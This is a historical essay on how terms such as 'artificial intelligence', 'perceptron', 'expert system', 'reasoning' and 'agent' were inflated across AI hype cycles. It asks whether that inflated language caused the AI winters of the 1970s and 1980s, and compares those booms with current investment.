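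The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop on artificial intelligence, about half of what the organizers had asked for. Most participants came only for short visits, and McCarthy recalled no real joint work. Newell and Simon, who brought their program Logic Theorist, went on calling their subject "complex information processing" rather than "artificial intelligence" for some years.

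Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, objects that calling the central claim of the 1955 proposal a conjecture let the researchers avoid defending it or defining its terms. The complaint about definitions is fair, but research proposals normally start from something nobody has shown. In 1955, "artificial intelligence" was the name of a goal, and a goal can be ambitious without misdescribing anything. The term became inflated when people began to use it for the programs.

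### The perceptron and the General Problem Solver

*The Design of an Intelligent Automaton* (Rosenblatt, 1958) introduced the perceptron, an early neural network, as a machine that responds "like the human mind". The US Navy paid for the research and, according to a New York Times report that Mitchell quotes, expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence.

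What it could do in 1958 was learn to tell squares from circles. Light sensors were wired at random to two sets of units, one set for each answer. When an experimenter showed the perceptron a square and forced the right answer, the active units in the "square" set gained more strength than those in the "circle" set. Given a new shape, the perceptron added up the strengths *v* of the active units in each set and answered "square" if

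Σ v (square set) > Σ v (circle set).

With 100 units in each set and 100 examples of each shape, Rosenblatt calculated that the perceptron would be right 92% of the time on shapes it had already seen and 85% of the time on new ones. Simulations on an IBM computer supported the theory. This was impressive because nobody had to program a definition of a square. But Rosenblatt had begun the article by promising a machine that could identify its surroundings "without any human training or control", and this version needed an experimenter to supply the answers. Without them, it ended up giving the same answer to everything.

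Rosenblatt later blamed the popular press for the hype. *Principles of Neurodynamics* (Rosenblatt, 1962) compares reporters to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and quotes the headline "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks". Rosenblatt also insists there that a perceptron is a model of the brain, not a device for "artificial intelligence". The press deserves only part of the blame, since Rosenblatt's own article made the comparison with the human mind. According to punctum books' description of its book *Perceptron*, the funders, the press and the inventor all oversold the machine. Some of the coverage was reasonable. The headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*, exaggerates with "brain", but the perceptron did learn from examples.

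In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a mathematical analysis of what simple perceptrons couldn't do. The standard example is a unit that should switch on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Suppose the unit switches on when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t,

where each input *x* is 1 if on and 0 if off, the *w*s are adjustable weights and *t* is a threshold. The unit must respond to either input alone, so w₁ > t and w₂ > t. It must stay off when both inputs are off, so t ≥ 0. But then w₁ + w₂ > 2t ≥ t, so it also switches on when both inputs are on, and no choice of weights can prevent this. Networks with more layers can avoid the problem, but a practical way to train them became widely known only in 1986.

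Newell, Simon and Shaw called a program of the late 1950s the General Problem Solver. It compared its current position with its goal and looked for a step that would reduce the difference. The format was general enough to describe many kinds of problem, but in practice the program solved logic exercises and small puzzles. McDermott, who coined the term "wishful mnemonic", thought a better name would have been "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

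The trouble with such general methods was the number of possibilities. If there are *b* options at each step, a solution of *n* steps is one of

N = bⁿ

sequences. With ten options, there are a million sequences of six steps and a trillion of twelve. A computer 1,000 times faster could search only three steps further in the same time. Yet in 1960 Simon predicted that within much less than 25 years machines would be able to replace people in "any and all human functions in organizations".

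### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research, so it asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view. After two months of reading and talking to researchers, Lighthill concluded that no part of the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised". His survey was published with comments by other scientists in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He attributed much of the shortfall to how quickly the number of possibilities grew. Programs succeeded only when their designers had built in a lot of human knowledge about the particular problem, which weakened the case for a general method.

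Lighthill also doubted that AI was a single field. Some of it was advanced automation, such as reading printed characters, and some used computers to model the nervous system. Lighthill thought both worthwhile. Work on machines that mimic human abilities without doing a useful job, which Lighthill called "building robots", was supposed to connect them, but progress there had been the most discouraging. Without that connection, "artificial intelligence" was a name for two largely unrelated subjects.

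In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy replied that this classification left out the field's main aim, which was to study problem solving itself, whether by a person, an animal or a machine. But McCarthy conceded that faith in the General Problem Solver and a later system had led to published predictions that proved wrong, and wrote that it would be "a great relief" if inventors of such schemes were more guarded about their hopes. McCarthy also complained of "look ma, no hands" papers, which announce that a computer has done something new without explaining how.

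Some of Lighthill's judgements turned out to be too pessimistic. He wrote in his survey that recognising handwritten characters "appears completely out of reach". By 1996 commercial machines were reading handwritten numbers on cheques with a neural network from Bell Labs, as the historian Thomas Haigh recounts in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM.

### "Knowledge" in the 1980s

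In the 1970s AI researchers came to agree that programs needed a lot of specific knowledge, and in the 1980s companies made this a selling point. In an "expert system", knowledge meant a list of if–then rules, whereas in everyday use someone who knows medicine understands it well enough to deal with an unusual patient. "Knowledge engineers" interviewed specialists, drafted rules, ran them on test cases and corrected the ones that led to mistakes.

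An expert system might, for example, contain the rule "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, test for meningitis". A doctor also knows that sleeping on a bad sofa can cause a stiff neck, but the program can't take that into account unless somebody writes another rule. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the best-known promoter of expert systems, nevertheless maintained that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional, according to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM.

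The term "expert system" was sometimes nearly accurate. The computer maker DEC used a program called XCON, which began with 480 rules, to work out which parts a customer's order needed. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. "Expert" was a fair description of a program doing that one job. Sellers inflated the word when they let customers assume that a program would also handle cases its rules didn't cover.

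Japan's government started its Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build a new kind of computer around AI, one that could converse in ordinary language. Feigenbaum, who also co-founded three companies, told Americans that Japan would overtake them in computing and called for "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". The US military research agency DARPA started its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, and Britain and the European Community started their own programmes. Companies joined in too, and Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts investment at about $1 billion in 1985 alone.

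The expert systems boom ended mainly because the programs were expensive to maintain and unreliable outside their narrow subjects. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems. If we assume for illustration that each cost $100,000 a year, upkeep came to $5.9 million, which was well worth paying to save $40 million. A company a tenth of the size with a similar system might save only $4 million, less than the cost of upkeep. Cheaper general-purpose machines also soon overtook the special computers that many companies had bought to run AI programs.

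DARPA gave up on its self-driving military vehicle at the end of 1987. Mitchell writes that the Fifth Generation project's methods proved as brittle as expert systems. The project's original goals quietly disappeared in the 1990s, according to an archived Wikipedia article, *AI winter*.

### Dropping the label and taking it up again

McDermott anticipated much of this at a conference in 1984, where he described a worst case in which expectations collapsed, nobody could get money "for anything connected with AI", and everybody hurriedly renamed their research projects. Some people were already calling such a collapse an "AI winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war.

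AI researchers had sometimes renamed their work before. When Britain returned to AI in 1982, nine years after Lighthill's report, it called its programme "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems". After the boom of the 1980s ended, Senator recalls, research proposals used terms such as "machine intelligence" and "decision support" to avoid "AI". Mitchell, who finished a doctorate in 1990, was advised to leave "artificial intelligence" out of job applications. In industry, rule-based programs came back as "business logic", much as some companies dropped "dot.com" from their names after the crash of 2000.

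Neural network researchers mostly called their work machine learning because the AI establishment didn't want it. A standard AI textbook of 1983 dismissed learning from random networks in two sentences. By 2011, machine learning researchers had little interest in the AI establishment either. Michael Wooldridge, who was chairing the main European AI conference, invited machine learning specialists to help choose its papers, but few were interested.

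The term "AI" then came back into use because of money and prestige. IBM presented its question-answering system Watson as AI when the system won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Companies began to invest heavily after a neural network won an image recognition contest in 2012. "AI" now refers mainly to neural networks, which the textbook had dismissed and Rosenblatt had declined to call artificial intelligence.

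These name changes make it hard to measure how severe the AI winters were. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell until about 1999 and recovered only in the early 2010s. But the counts leave out people who had moved to conferences under other names. IBM's speech recognition group made great progress in the 1980s with statistical methods, but IBM didn't consider that work AI.

### The AI effect

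An opposite pressure, called the AI effect, leads people to stop counting an ability as intelligence once machines have it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler described it as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". Phillips (1999) used a similar saying, *If It Works, It's Not AI*, as the title of a thesis on the AI companies of the 1980s.

Changing one's standard for intelligence after a machine meets it can be fair. In the 1970s McCarthy thought that master-level chess would probably require programs to recognise patterns of play as good players do, but IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 largely by searching enormous numbers of positions. Its win gave people who had thought chess at that level would *require* general intelligence good reason to conclude that it didn't. But anyone who had said that a machine able to beat the champion would *be* intelligent, and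 took it back afterwards, was moving the goalposts. Critics do the same if they respond to the mathematical proofs of 2026 by adopting a stricter standard for reasoning than the one they held before.

The AI effect also makes the field's history look worse than it was. Database companies such as Oracle built rule-based processing into their products, where it became an ordinary feature. People rarely count this as a success for expert systems, while the companies that failed still appear in most accounts of the AI winter. Selling a rule-based program as "business logic" could reflect the AI effect, if customers no longer found it remarkable, or deliberate relabelling, if the seller wanted to avoid a discredited name.

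### How the present differs

The table compares the earlier cases with the three words that matter most now.

| Term | Claim | Ability delivered at the time | Main source of money | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Artificial intelligence" (1955) | Machines could in principle simulate all of intelligence | An existing theorem prover and a program that learned checkers | Rockefeller Foundation | None |
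| "Perceptron" (1958) | A machine that responds like the human mind | Telling simple shapes apart | US Navy | Minsky and Papert's analysis (1969) |
| "General Problem Solver" (late 1950s) | One method for all kinds of problem | Logic exercises and small puzzles | Mostly the US military | Lighthill's criticism of general methods (1973) |
| "Knowledge" and "expert" (1980s) | A few hundred rules can match a professional | Useful work in narrow subjects | Governments and companies | Whether customers kept paying for upkeep |
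| "Reasoning" (2020s) | Models think through hard problems | Proofs of famous conjectures; less certain where answers are hard to check | Large technology companies and investors | Proof checkers in mathematics, benchmarks elsewhere |
| "Agent" (2020s) | Software that acts for its user | Long software tasks and everyday errands, though some products are only chatbots | Large technology companies and investors | Timed tasks and customers' experience |
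| "Alignment" (2020s) | Models do what people want | Answers that people rate highly | Large technology companies and investors | Evaluators who depend on companies for access |

The biggest difference is in what the systems can do. When newspapers wrote about a conscious machine in 1958, the perceptron could tell squares from circles, whereas by 2026 AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Neural networks can also now see, talk and write, three of the abilities the Navy predicted in 1958. The reports of 1958 were still inaccurate, because they encouraged readers to expect these abilities from a machine that was nowhere near having them.

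AI also has far more users now than in earlier hype cycles. Expert systems were used inside a limited number of companies, but more than a billion people now use AI. Haigh argues in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the name "artificial intelligence" still leads customers to credit language models with abilities they lack. That is probably true of some products, but people who use a chatbot every day can discover many of its faults themselves, whereas newspaper readers in 1958 could not try the perceptron they read about.

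Investment is also much larger this time. Senator cites corporate AI investment of more than $252 billion in 2024. The $1 billion of 1985 is worth about $3 billion in 2024 prices, so investment was more than 80 times as high, although the two figures don't count exactly the same things. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. The building boom has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than their businesses bring in.

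This spending could disappoint investors even if terms like "reasoning" and "agent" describe the systems accurately. As a rough illustration, a 10% annual return on $3 trillion would be $300 billion a year, or $300 for each of a billion users. A model could prove a famous conjecture without earning that much. Senator thinks a boom can end in disillusionment, in a gradual return to realism or in "explosion", where the technology meets or exceeds expectations. His example of an explosion is the internet, which transformed the world, but only after many investors had lost money in the dot-com crash.

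### Whether inflated words caused the collapses

The events of the 1970s are a weaker example than people usually assume of inflated language causing a collapse. Such language could plausibly do so by raising expectations, which attract money that the technology then fails to justify. But in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh argues that the Science Research Council commissioned Lighthill's report specifically to justify withdrawing money from one laboratory, Donald Michie's in Edinburgh. In the United States, Congress restricted military research funding in 1973 because of worries about the armed forces' influence on universities during the Vietnam War, not because of how AI researchers described their work. The law barred the agency that later became DARPA from funding anything without a direct military use.

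Haigh also doubts that the field as a whole shrank. The main American association for AI enthusiasts had 1,241 members when the Lighthill report appeared in 1973 and about 3,500 by mid-1978. But Mitchell describes sharp funding cuts in both countries. Both may be right, because membership measures interest, not funding. A few famous laboratories could have lost generous grants while many smaller groups grew.

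The case for blaming language is stronger for the 1980s, when Feigenbaum's warnings about Japan helped to unlock public money and DARPA sold its programme to Congress with promises of direct military uses. But the failures had practical causes. Rules would have been expensive to maintain, and the special computers poor value, under any name. Minsky and Papert's proof would likewise have held if Rosenblatt had given the perceptron a more modest name.

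Exaggeration doesn't always lead to a collapse. Haigh points out that computer graphics and databases eventually surpassed the overoptimistic predictions made about them in the 1960s. Relational databases, which store information in linked tables, began much as expert systems did, with bold ideas of disputed practicality sold by start-ups with university connections. Companies found the databases useful and kept buying them. This suggests that how useful the product was mattered more than how modest the claims were. But "relational database" is also a much duller name than "expert system", so the comparison can't rule out an effect of language.

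Inflated terminology probably made the booms bigger and the disappointments worse, but there is little evidence that it caused the collapses alone. It may have had more influence on how far the damage spread. Lighthill could attack AI as a whole because its researchers had grouped very different projects under that name, and McDermott expected a backlash against anything associated with it. IBM's speech researchers, who didn't call their work AI, kept making progress through the late 1980s.

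The term "AI" covers even more now than it did in earlier hype cycles. Bender lists programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, translate, recommend products and generate text, all of which people call AI. If investors lose faith in one of these, they may doubt the others because they share the name, including those that work.
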